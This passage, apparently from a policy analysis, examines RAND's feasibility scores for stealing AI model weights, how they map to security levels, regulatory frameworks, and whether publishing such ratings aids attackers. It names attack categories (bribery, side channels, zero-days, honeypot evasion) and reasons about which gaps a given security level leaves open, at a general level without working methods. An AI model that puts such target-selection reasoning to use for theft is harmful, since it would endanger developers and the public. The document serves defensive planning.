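The second set of scores is more plausible, given how much the tools have changed, but it relies heavily on half a trial. The evidence supports ranges of 1 to 2 for amateurs and 2 to 3 for lone professionals better than it supports new single numbers. It also supports adding an asterisk to the row.

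An analyst who raises these scores has to avoid counting AI twice. One person whose AI agents do a team's work could already count as OC3, where the score is 4. The analyst can move that person to OC3 or raise the score for the weaker class, but doing both would exaggerate the threat. Raising the score is probably clearer for developers, who think of amateurs as people with little money and training, whatever software they use.

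### Defenders have the same tools

Software companies can also use AI to find flaws in their own software and fix them before attackers exploit them. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever". *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

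If this continues, the chance that the weakness exists, one of the three probabilities behind a RAND score, will fall as the attacker's skill rises. Suppose AI doubles an attacker's chance of exploiting an unknown flaw from 30% to 60%, but halves the chance that the target has one within the attacker's reach from 80% to 40%. The product stays at 24%, so the score stays at 2. The curl result somewhat supports this argument, since the model found almost nothing in code that people had already searched thoroughly.

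A fix protects only the companies that install it. Once the vendor publishes a fix, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but an attacker can study the change and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Some of the risk then moves from the zero-day row to the row for unpatched software, where the scores are higher. A developer that updates within hours gains from the faster fixes, while one that takes weeks may end up worse off.

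Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI will help attackers more than defenders for now, and that defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The NCSC has also said that autonomous defenses aren't mature enough to rely on. That seems right in the short term, because an attacker's agent can fail many times with little consequence, while a defender's agent can interrupt the business by shutting down the wrong server.

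RAND's standard target may also change over a longer period. If every company gets good AI defenses with its ordinary software, the average company will be harder to attack than it was in 2024, and analysts comparing scores from different years will have to allow for that.

### Who keeps the table up to date

RAND publishes the table and is the obvious organization to maintain it. It revised *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) in June 2024, but only to add acknowledgments, correct the formatting and expand the appendix on attack vectors. Two of the original researchers, Sella Nevo and Henry Alexander Bradley, also worked on RAND's 2026 study of research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say their study extends the 2024 framework "rather than replacing it", and its scores are for research ideas, so it didn't update the 2024 scores for weights.

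RAND offers the table to help developers calibrate their own threat models, and it intends them to adjust the ratings to fit their circumstances and private information. A developer that has seen AI agents probing its network should update its own ratings without waiting for a new edition.

On when to revise a rating, RAND names general causes of change, such as new kinds of attack and new infrastructure that makes existing attacks more accessible. The NCSC came closer to proposing a specific trigger when, according to Zorz, it urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy result. In its own post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC says AI progress changes the "risk calculus" for all organizations.

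A developer could turn this into a more precise rule, and revise a score in any of these cases:

- A test shows the attack working within the time and budget of a class that scores 3 or less.
- Investigators catch that class of attacker using it.
- Its cost falls tenfold, which is the difference between the OC1 and OC2 budgets.
- A new defense becomes standard at ordinary companies.

Zero Energy comes close to meeting the first condition for the zero-day row. The attacks the NCSC described in November may meet the second condition for exposed credentials, depending on who carried them out.

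The last condition is the easiest to overlook, because a successful attack makes news and a gradual improvement in defenses usually doesn't. A developer that reacts only to news will keep raising scores and seldom lower any. Fixed review dates would help correct this. For the zero-day row, even a yearly review would have missed the change between April and December 2026. The row for armed break-ins could probably go several years without review.

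## Turning scores into security requirements

RAND uses the feasibility scores to decide which defenses belong in each security level. A defense against an attack vector is first included at the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that vector. For example, if amateurs (OC1) and lone professionals (OC2) score 1 and crime syndicates (OC3) score 2, the defense is first included in SL3. Because the levels are cumulative, SL4 and SL5 also include it.

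### All 38 rows under the rule

The table sorts the vectors by the level at which a defense first becomes necessary. It separates those that only just pass the cutoff, with a score of 2, from those that pass more clearly.

| Level | Vectors | First passing score is 2 | First passing score is 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 10 | Reported flaws without a full fix; password cracking; expanding illegitimate access; incorrect settings; spare copies of the data; prompts that run an attacker's code; planted portable devices | Unpatched software; social engineering; exposed credentials |
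| SL2 | 5 | Individual zero-days; flaws in machine-learning software; tampering with machine-learning components; services and equipment the company uses; outside code it builds in | None |
| SL3 | 14 | Zero-days at scale; encryption or login flaws; code flaws in the access control system; secrets that undermine a protocol; less secure ways to log in; distillation; disconnected networks; wiretaps; vendors with information; access the company approves | Direct physical access; devices in other locations; bribery; extortion |
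| SL4 | 8 | Intentional backdoors; model extraction; side channels; breaking hardware security; armed break-in | Evading physical access controls; candidate placement; leverage over the company |
| SL5 | 1 | Military takeover | None |

A developer therefore needs some defense against 15 vectors at SL2, 29 at SL3, 37 at SL4 and all 38 at SL5.

RAND's text mentions eight state-only vectors but its table has nine, probably because eight first pass at OC4 and the ninth, military takeover, first passes at OC5.

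The rule determines when a developer needs a defense, but not how strong the defense must be. Under the rule alone, a developer could move from SL4 to SL5 just by preparing for an attack by an army, even though the two levels differ mostly in how strong their defenses must be. For example, the score for getting an agent hired rises from 3 for OC4 to 5 for OC5, so hiring checks that are sufficient for SL4 may be too weak for SL5. The scores show that the threat grows, but someone still has to decide what better checks would look like.

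### How much depends on one point

In 28 of the 38 rows, the first passing score is a 2. If that score were one point lower in each of these rows, 27 of the 28 defenses would move up exactly one level, and the defense against military takeover would no longer belong to any level.

Raising a score by one point changes the result as often as lowering one. In the 28 rows that first pass above OC1, the next weaker class scores 1, so raising that score to 2 would introduce the defense one level earlier. Only three rows (unpatched software, social engineering and exposed credentials) would stay at the same level if any single score changed by one point.

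The ten 2s and nine 1s in the OC3 column, which cover half the vectors in the table, matter most for a developer aiming at SL3. A one-point error in any of them would wrongly add a vector to the developer's list or leave one out.

Errors of this size are quite possible, because a change from 25% to 15% is enough to turn a 2 into a 1, and a handful of experts could easily be off by that much. The risk is greatest in the state columns, where opinions varied most. Nine vectors first pass at a state class, six of them with a 2. Those six include side channels, hardware security, armed break-ins and military takeover, all from categories where RAND reported that answers varied widely.

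The choice of cut-off matters as well. Setting it at "above 1" is the cautious option, because no lower cut-off would exclude anything. A stricter test of feasibility would produce very different levels:

| A vector counts as feasible if it scores | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 | No level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 (RAND's rule) | 10 | 5 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 2 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
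| Above 3 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

Raising the cutoff from 20% to 40% would put defenses against side channels and armed break-ins in SL5 and leave only three vectors for SL1. A developer that finds RAND's SL4 too expensive could remove much of that expense this way without disputing any of the scores.

The effect on real defenses is smaller than these counts suggest, because many measures protect against several vectors. A guarded server room helps against both hardware attacks and direct physical access, which scores 3 for OC3, so it would stay in SL3 even if the hardware scores changed. Specialized measures are more sensitive to changes in individual scores. Shielding a room against radio emissions does little except block side channels, so the security level it belongs to may depend on whether a few people thought a state's chance of success was 15% or 25%.

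### Many attempts at a low chance

The rule uses the chance that one operation succeeds, but a developer may face many operations. If each attempt has a 10% chance, the attack scores 1. The chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

Over 20 attempts, a 1% chance per attempt grows to 18% and a 19% chance grows to 99%, though both score 1.

The cut-off doesn't account for repeated attempts. To keep the total risk below 20%, a developer would need the chance of success per attempt to be below about 1.1% for 20 independent attempts, or about 0.2% for 100. RAND's scale can't distinguish chances that small.

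This matters most for the weaker classes, because there are far more amateurs and opportunists than top-priority state operations. A single 20% cut-off is therefore more lenient toward the classes that make the most attempts.

The 88% is the chance of gaining one useful step toward the weights, not of stealing them. It also assumes that repeated attempts on one company are independent, which they aren't. If they all rely on a weakness that one company in ten has, the chance stays at 10% however many attempts are made. The true figure is probably somewhere between 10% and 88%. A developer should still consider cheap defenses against vectors that score 1 for a class of attacker that constantly targets it.

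### Chains of attacks

A complete theft usually takes several steps, so it is harder than any one of them. Suppose it takes three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, which scores 4. The chance that all three succeed is 0.7³, or 34%, which scores 2.

The 70% here is the chance of each step once the previous ones have succeeded, which RAND's published scores don't give. The answer also depends heavily on how the steps are related:

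| Situation | Chance of completing all three steps | Equivalent score |
|---|---|---|
| Every step has an independent 70% chance | 34% | 2 |
| Half of companies are careless (90% per step) and half are careful (50% per step) | 43% | 3 |
| The first step alerts the defenders half the time, which cuts each later step to 20% | 19% | 1 |
| The attacker has two independent 70% routes through each step | 75% | 4 |

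In the second row, the average chance per step is still 70%, but an attacker who gets through one step has probably found a careless company. In the third row, an alarm that sounds only half the time, and doesn't stop the intruder outright, nearly halves the chance of theft.

The last row shows a weakness of setting requirements one vector at a time. Closing one of the two routes at each of the three steps takes three defenses and lowers the thief's chance of success from 75% to 34%. Closing both routes at a single step takes only two defenses and makes the theft impossible. Real defenses are never perfect, but the comparison favors heavily guarding a step that every thief must take. For weights, the obvious candidate is copying terabytes of data out of the network.

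### The critique of risk matrices

RAND's grid resembles a risk matrix, a table that combines ratings of a hazard's frequency and severity into a priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can also give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

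Not all of this applies to RAND's grid, which has no column for harm. But the grid clearly does lump different risks together, because the cut-off treats a 21% chance and a 95% chance alike while separating 19% from 21%.

The ranking errors appear when a developer adds its own harm ratings, as many security teams would. Suppose it gives any loss between $10 million and $100 million a severity of 3 and multiplies that by the feasibility score. An attack with a 39% chance of causing a $99 million loss has a feasibility score of 2, so its total is 6. An attack with a 41% chance of causing an $11 million loss has a feasibility score of 3, so its total is 9. The second attack ranks higher, although its expected loss is only $4.5 million, compared with $38.6 million for the first.

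Cox also warns that matrices can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random, when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Weight theft may well fit that pattern, because amateurs attack constantly but seldom get far, while top-priority state operations are rare but could take all the weights.

Cox also objects that categories don't show how to divide a budget. The cut-off has this problem too, since it puts a $50,000 fix and a $50 million building on the same list if both address vectors that first pass at OC4. A developer that can't afford the whole list has to work out for itself which item reduces risk most per dollar.

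Talbot, a practitioner who agrees with most of the published criticism, objects that critics often test a poorly defined matrix without considering the information people put into it. This is a fair defense of a matrix with well-defined inputs. RAND's scores have probability bands and a written definition of success, which many matrices lack, but these don't remove the jump at 20%.

### How RAND softened the rule

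RAND collected possible measures from government guidance, security reports, academic papers and its interviews, then used the scores to help assign them to levels rather than applying the cut-off mechanically. It revised the resulting benchmarks (the lists of measures for each level) through repeated consultation with experts. They considered how measures interact and where a developer needs several layers of protection in case one fails. When experts disagreed, RAND looked for reasonable compromises.

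This process addresses some of the problems above. An expert can point out that three measures all depend on the same administrator, or that a vector with a low score is cheap to block. Layered defenses also make a one-point scoring error less serious, because a thief who gets past one layer still faces the next.

However, expert review makes the levels harder to check, because an outsider can recalculate the table above in an afternoon but can't reproduce the compromises reached in review. For example, one measure in RAND's SL2 benchmark keeps the weights on servers and off laptops. The score for stealing spare copies already passes the cut-off for amateurs, so the cut-off alone would put a defense against that theft in SL1. RAND may have thought the measure too demanding for SL1, or may have had other vectors in mind.

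The procedure also lacks a final test, because nobody has published scores for a company with SL3 or SL4 defenses. The gap scores in RAND's 2026 study of research ideas come closer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest using their benchmarks to check whether an organization consistently falls short of what experts expect or reaches the same goal in a slightly different way.

### A standard for the top level

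Nevo and colleagues wrote in a 2024 RAND report that the levels were "not meant to be used as a standard". Others have since started to write one, including the SL5 Task Force at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* cites RAND's 38 vectors and describes the five levels as ones that frontier developers "should look to achieve". RAND left open which models should get which level, or any protection at all.

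The cut-off doesn't help set priorities at SL5, because all 38 vectors score above 1 for OC5. The task force's draft standard, dated March 2026, prioritizes measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chips. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. That schedule is ambitious, given that the Institute for Security and Technology says current best practices fall short of SL5 and developers on their present path will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research.

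The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, and lists what SL5 would add or change. Its main requirements for the weights include:

- a network with no connection to the outside world
- "Weight Enclaves" inside that network, each in a single building, which run only approved and signed code
- a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave, which should prevent theft even if other defenses fail
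- shielded racks for the machines that handle the weights
- two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites

The speed limit is an example of guarding a step that nearly every thief must take. But it could also be very burdensome, because larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. According to the draft, this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

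The standard also aims to prevent sabotage, keep systems available, and protect research and model outputs. RAND's scores measure steps toward stealing weights, so they provide little basis for requirements that serve these goals. The draft lists several open questions, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

### Levels in company frameworks

Companies use the RAND levels to set how well they must protect a model based on what it can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal as a rule that if a model reaches a stated degree of danger, the company's controls must reach a stated strength. A RAND level can specify that strength.

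Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a minimum security level for each of its "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. It addressed these recommendations to the whole field. The current version, 3.1 (Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026), took effect in April. It raises the minimum for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. That level is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

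Those additions describe most of OC3, so 2+ falls between SL2 and SL3. Those two levels differ by 14 vectors in the grid, and the label doesn't show how many of those 2+ covers. An in-between level may suit the company's risks better than either of RAND's, but it loses part of the advantage of a shared scale.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed commitments. Its earlier policy promised to pause development if the company couldn't put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, so it no longer commits on its own to certain measures, including one of RAND's levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, begins with recommendations for the whole industry.

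Anthropic's argument is reasonable when applied to competition, since a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead. It is weaker when applied to theft, because a stolen model is just as dangerous even if rivals' models were equally easy to steal.

Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall at all the companies together. The scores measure written commitments rather than actual security, and some of the frameworks have changed since.

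### Levels and the law

A security level combines a goal with a list of measures, and regulators can enforce either. SL3's goal is to stop crime syndicates and insiders, and an inspector can't easily verify that a company meets it. The inspector can check that the company has the measures in the SL3 benchmark, but a company could have them all and still be vulnerable.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to promote better security: government-enforced standards, approval for sale to federal agencies, industry certification, and self-regulation with government help. Mitch, Malone and colleagues expect enforced standards to achieve the most security, at the highest cost to industry. These standards would prescribe some measures and also set goals, including protection against other states. Voluntary schemes would probably require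 less, because companies that find the requirements too strict can decline to join.

The American state laws passed so far mostly require companies to write and publish their own rules. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million that trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 1, 2027, these developers must file a disclosure statement with the state. From January 1, 2028, they must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties". They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply.

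New York's law also takes effect in January 2027, while California's has applied since January 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice because developers operate in all three states.

The Illinois provisions on frameworks require developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, but don't specify an attacker class or a security level. A framework based on SL2 and one based on SL4 could therefore both comply. RAND's levels could still gain legal force indirectly, because a developer that writes SL3 into its framework must then follow it.

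California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, as Stelling and colleagues point out, so a lawyer might well advise leaving out the number and promising "strong" security instead. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting a minimum level themselves, but they would then be giving legal weight to a list that depends on many scores of 2.

The Illinois law also won't do much to improve those scores. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death, injury, or harm that the act classifies as catastrophic. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must send the legislature and the governor anonymized totals of reported incidents every year. A foreign intelligence service could copy a model and study it without causing any of these harms, and the theft would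 not appear in those totals.

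## Whether publishing the ratings helps attackers

Several US states require, or will soon require, AI developers to publish how they protect their weights. Thieves can read these disclosures, as well as the estimate RAND has already published of which routes each class of attacker could use.

### Four kinds of information hazard

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Four of the types it lists are relevant to a feasibility table.

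A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. RAND's grid contains almost no such details. For example, a criminal can't learn from a 4 for bribery whom to approach or what to offer.

An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Sometimes just learning that something is possible creates the hazard, as with the first nuclear bomb. The list of 38 vectors could be such a hazard, but attackers had already used the vast majority of them. RAND's interviewers asked experts for real cases that were publicly available. An interim report from 2023 had also listed about 40 vectors, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

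An attention hazard arises when someone points out especially promising options, even if they are already known. The scores fit this type of hazard best. Attackers have countless options to search through, and Bostrom warns that the more closely defenders focus on their own greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to attackers.

A signaling hazard arises when an action or statement reveals a hidden quality of the person or organization behind it. Bostrom's examples are mostly about reputation, but a company also reveals a hidden quality when it announces a low security level.

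For a crime syndicate (OC3) seeking an average company's weights, the attention hazard has a rough upper limit of 30 percentage points. If each score stands for the middle of its band, a syndicate that chose one of the 38 vectors at random would have a 43% chance of a useful step toward the weights, compared with 73% if it chose at random from the 13 vectors that score 4 or 5. The real gain is probably far smaller, because syndicates don't choose at random and the 13 include unpatched software, social engineering and bribery, which most criminals would think of without help.

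### What defenders gain

RAND acknowledges that companies know things about their own security that they can't responsibly publish. But without a shared vocabulary, outsiders can hardly discuss a company's security at all. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo uses this vocabulary to point out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for a comparable danger. Google DeepMind has since raised its minimum for misuse risks, though it isn't clear that such criticism was the reason.

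Defenders also have more to learn than attackers about some methods. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that most security staff probably don't know about the $180 remote-control USB cable in RAND's report. Anyone can buy the cable, so staff who would otherwise plug it in are the most likely to learn from a public list.

Another argument for publishing is that the strongest attackers almost certainly know the routes already. But they can also learn from the ratings what defenders believe. Suppose an intelligence agency can reliably carry out an attack that RAND's experts scored as a 2. The agency learns from the score that defenders probably underrate the attack and may have put off guarding against it. This is the best argument against publishing the scores for OC4 and OC5, but it has limited force because an agency would learn much more by finding out which defenses a particular developer has installed.

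### The dispute over software flaws

Long before computers, people argued about whether publishing security weaknesses helps attackers. In the 1850s the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs, who had publicly picked some of the most respected English locks, defended open discussion of their weaknesses, arguing that burglars already knew more than he could teach them.

Security researchers have had much the same dispute about software since at least the 1990s. Some favored publishing every flaw immediately, to warn users and shame vendors into fixing it. Others wanted to tell only the vendor. The usual compromise is to tell the vendor first, allow some time for a fix, and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, normally allows 90 days. The United States government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use.

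There is evidence for both sides. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues found that disclosing a software flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș studied 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Those early attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose as much as 100,000-fold.

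Disclosure can therefore both speed up the fix and lead to more attacks. The net effect depends on how quickly users install the fix, and many are slow. RAND describes criminals who made $5.9 million between 2015 and 2018 with ransomware that used flaws identified in 2010–2012. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a software flaw for which a fix had been available for more than two years. In other cases, attackers have exploited flaws within days of a fix, before most users could reasonably have installed it.

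Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders anyway. Vendors can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Attackers might also have found the flaw without the disclosure. That last reason is weaker than it sounds, because exploit developers often have a zero-day for years before anyone else finds it.

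Other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from the lock and key of a single room. The researcher conceded that there was no simple and completely effective fix except to give up master keys, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe attribute the dispute partly to a clash between two professions, since computer security people were used to weaknesses that a vendor could patch.

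Many of the routes in RAND's grid exploit weaknesses that, like those in the locks, can't be fixed quickly. A software update can't keep employees out of debt, and replacing a building takes years. But a feasibility score doesn't reveal a particular flaw, as the master-key paper did, so it is less useful to attackers. It is also less useful to defenders, because it shows them where to spend money without identifying what to repair.

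Two older studies that Shevlane and Dafoe discuss address cases closer to a feasibility table. Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel (2010) asked when a government should publish information that terrorists could use, such as weaknesses in nuclear power plants. They concluded that it depends on whether the attackers already know the information and whether openness can help the government find and fix more weaknesses. Peter Swire (2004) contrasted open-source software, which many outside programmers can help repair, with a minefield, whose location an army keeps secret because outsiders have little to teach it. RAND's general scores resemble the software because outside experts can correct them, while a list of one company's weak points is more like a map of the minefield.

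### Who gains from how much detail

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, where they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Amateurs (OC1) mostly lack the ability to use RAND's scores. Learning that a state can tap a telephone network doesn't help someone with $1,000 and a weekend. The top state operations can mostly work out what the scores would tell them. Lone professionals (OC2) and crime syndicates (OC3) are the most likely to be in the zone, especially a gang that is good at one kind of crime and is considering another.

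Which attackers benefit from publication depends on the kind of detail published. Ready-made attack code helps even people with very little skill, and AI agents that can read a technical paper and act on it probably make such papers useful to them too.

| What someone publishes | Main type of hazard | Attackers who gain most | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of attack | Idea | Hardly any | A checklist |
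| Scores by attacker class | Attention | OC2 and OC3, slightly; states learn what defenders believe | Priorities, and numbers that others can dispute |
| Working methods | Data | OC1 to OC3 | A way to test and repair their own systems |
| A named company's level or gaps | Signaling | Any class able to use the gaps | Public pressure on the company |

Suppose the scores help a syndicate, the attacker in the second row, choose better routes, making it 10% more likely to steal a developer's weights. Publication still reduces the risk if it also leads the developer to cut the syndicate's chance of success by more than about 9%, since 1.1 × 0.91 is roughly 1. For state attackers, the increase is probably close to zero, so even a small improvement in defense would be enough. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. Still, a developer that finds even one neglected route in the grid could plausibly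 cut the chance of theft by more than 9%, while a competent syndicate would struggle to get a 10% advantage from a list of mostly familiar crimes.

The fourth row is more worrying because an attacker can learn more from a company's level and RAND's grid together than from either alone. A syndicate that knows a company is at SL2 can look up the 14 vectors that first become feasible for OC3 and guess that some of them are open. If the company is at SL3, only nine vectors remain, and all nine score 1 for syndicates. A report that a company has reached SL3 may therefore send criminals elsewhere, while a state learns which nine vectors to check first. The guess would often be wrong because real defenses are uneven, but making it takes the attacker almost no effort. The press reports of December 2026 about OpenAI and Anthropic carry this risk, although they named only an approximate level and no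 specific gaps.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that a company considering a risky publication ask which decision it would want the whole field to adopt. They reject the excuse, which companies sometimes give, that a rival would soon publish the same thing. For security levels, the answer isn't obvious. If every developer published its level, thieves could identify the weakest developer, but so could customers, investors and regulators. If none did, a developer could stay at SL1 for years without anyone outside noticing.

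### What the authors published and what they advise keeping back

RAND published the full grid, real examples of nearly every vector, and the defensive measures for each level. For the few vectors without a public case, it gave similar cases. It also let its experts choose whether to be named.

RAND recommends more secrecy about a developer's own systems. At SL3, most employees shouldn't know the locations of honeypots, which are decoys (such as a fake copy of the weights) that raise an alarm when someone touches them. At SL4, the developer should also treat important details of its weight security as sensitive, and staff should discuss them only in places considered secure.

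RAND generally publishes the type of defense and hides the details of each installation. It followed this approach again in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), an openly published design for SL5 facilities that includes one-way network links. An attacker who reads about these links still can't send data the wrong way through them. Which copy of the weights is a honeypot has to stay secret, because the honeypot is useless once a thief knows it is fake.

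Thiergart and colleagues published less about attacks and more about defenses. Their draft SL5 standard covers the attack vectors in one sentence, without scores, and then sets out detailed requirements. It does not set exact limits on outgoing data, but it does list unsolved problems that could interest an attacker, such as whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centers against a state. Thiergart and colleagues judged that getting outside help mattered more than hiding these problems, which seems right for a system that nobody has finished building.

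Companies usually publish the security level they are aiming for, or a general description of their protections. In October 2023, for example, OpenAI said that it shared the weights of its proprietary models only with Microsoft. Attackers could learn from even this reassurance that Microsoft was also worth attacking, though the partnership was already well known.

### Ways to publish less

RAND can't effectively withdraw the 2024 grid because copies are widely available, and Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress information tend to make people more curious about it. RAND can still decide how to publish the next edition, but any restriction would make it harder for outsiders to check.

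RAND could keep the scores private and publish only the lowest security level at which each vector needs a defense. This would reduce 190 published numbers to 38, and states would learn much less about what defenders expect of them. But outsiders could no longer see that the level for 28 of the 38 vectors depends on a first passing score of 2, or that RAND's text and table give different counts of the vectors only states can use. The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is hard to check because it leaves out the individual scores.

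RAND could share sensitive details only with vetted parties by using FIRST's Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which security teams already use to mark how far a recipient may pass information on. Information marked red is only for the people who receive it, amber may go to others in their organization and its clients who need it, green may circulate within a community, and clear may go to anyone. RAND could label the general scores clear, working attack methods amber, and one company's security gaps red.

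The labels rely on people not to leak, and a leak becomes more likely as the group grows. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that if a chief executive is 98% sure of each of 50 employees with access to the weights, there is almost a two-thirds chance that at least one will leak them. The same arithmetic applies to a restricted table. The SL5 task force has about 100 people in its technical group. With 98% confidence in each of them, the chance that nobody leaks is 13%, and with 99.9% confidence it is 90%. The table's 190 digits fit on one sheet of paper, so it is easy to copy, but people have less reason to leak it than weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the 90% figure may be closer.

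Restricted sharing also leaves out people who could help. Thiergart and colleagues attribute some of their uncertainty to limited access to relevant information, even though former senior officials and security chiefs advised them. Nevo proposes faster security clearances for key industry staff and regular government reports to companies about threats to AI systems. Those measures would improve the ratings for the two state classes, where public evidence is scarcest. But a cleared expert who changed a 2 to a 4 couldn't explain why, so everyone else would have to trust the new score.

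Delaying publication works well for a particular flaw, because the vendor can use the time to fix it. A developer could likewise publish a red team's findings once it had closed the gaps. Delaying general scores helps much less. A few months wouldn't be enough to build a shielded server room, and after a year some scores would be out of date, as the zero-day row nearly was between April and December 2026. Defenders using those scores would be planning without accounting for attackers' newer tools.

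California's law lets a developer remove details from its published framework to protect cybersecurity, but the developer must describe what kind of details it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. For facts about a named company, this works better than publishing everything or nothing. An auditor or regulator who reads the full text can check whether a redaction protects a sensitive detail, such as a server's location, or hides a weakness, such as the absence of a guard. The public has to rely on the auditor, whom the developer usually chooses and pays.
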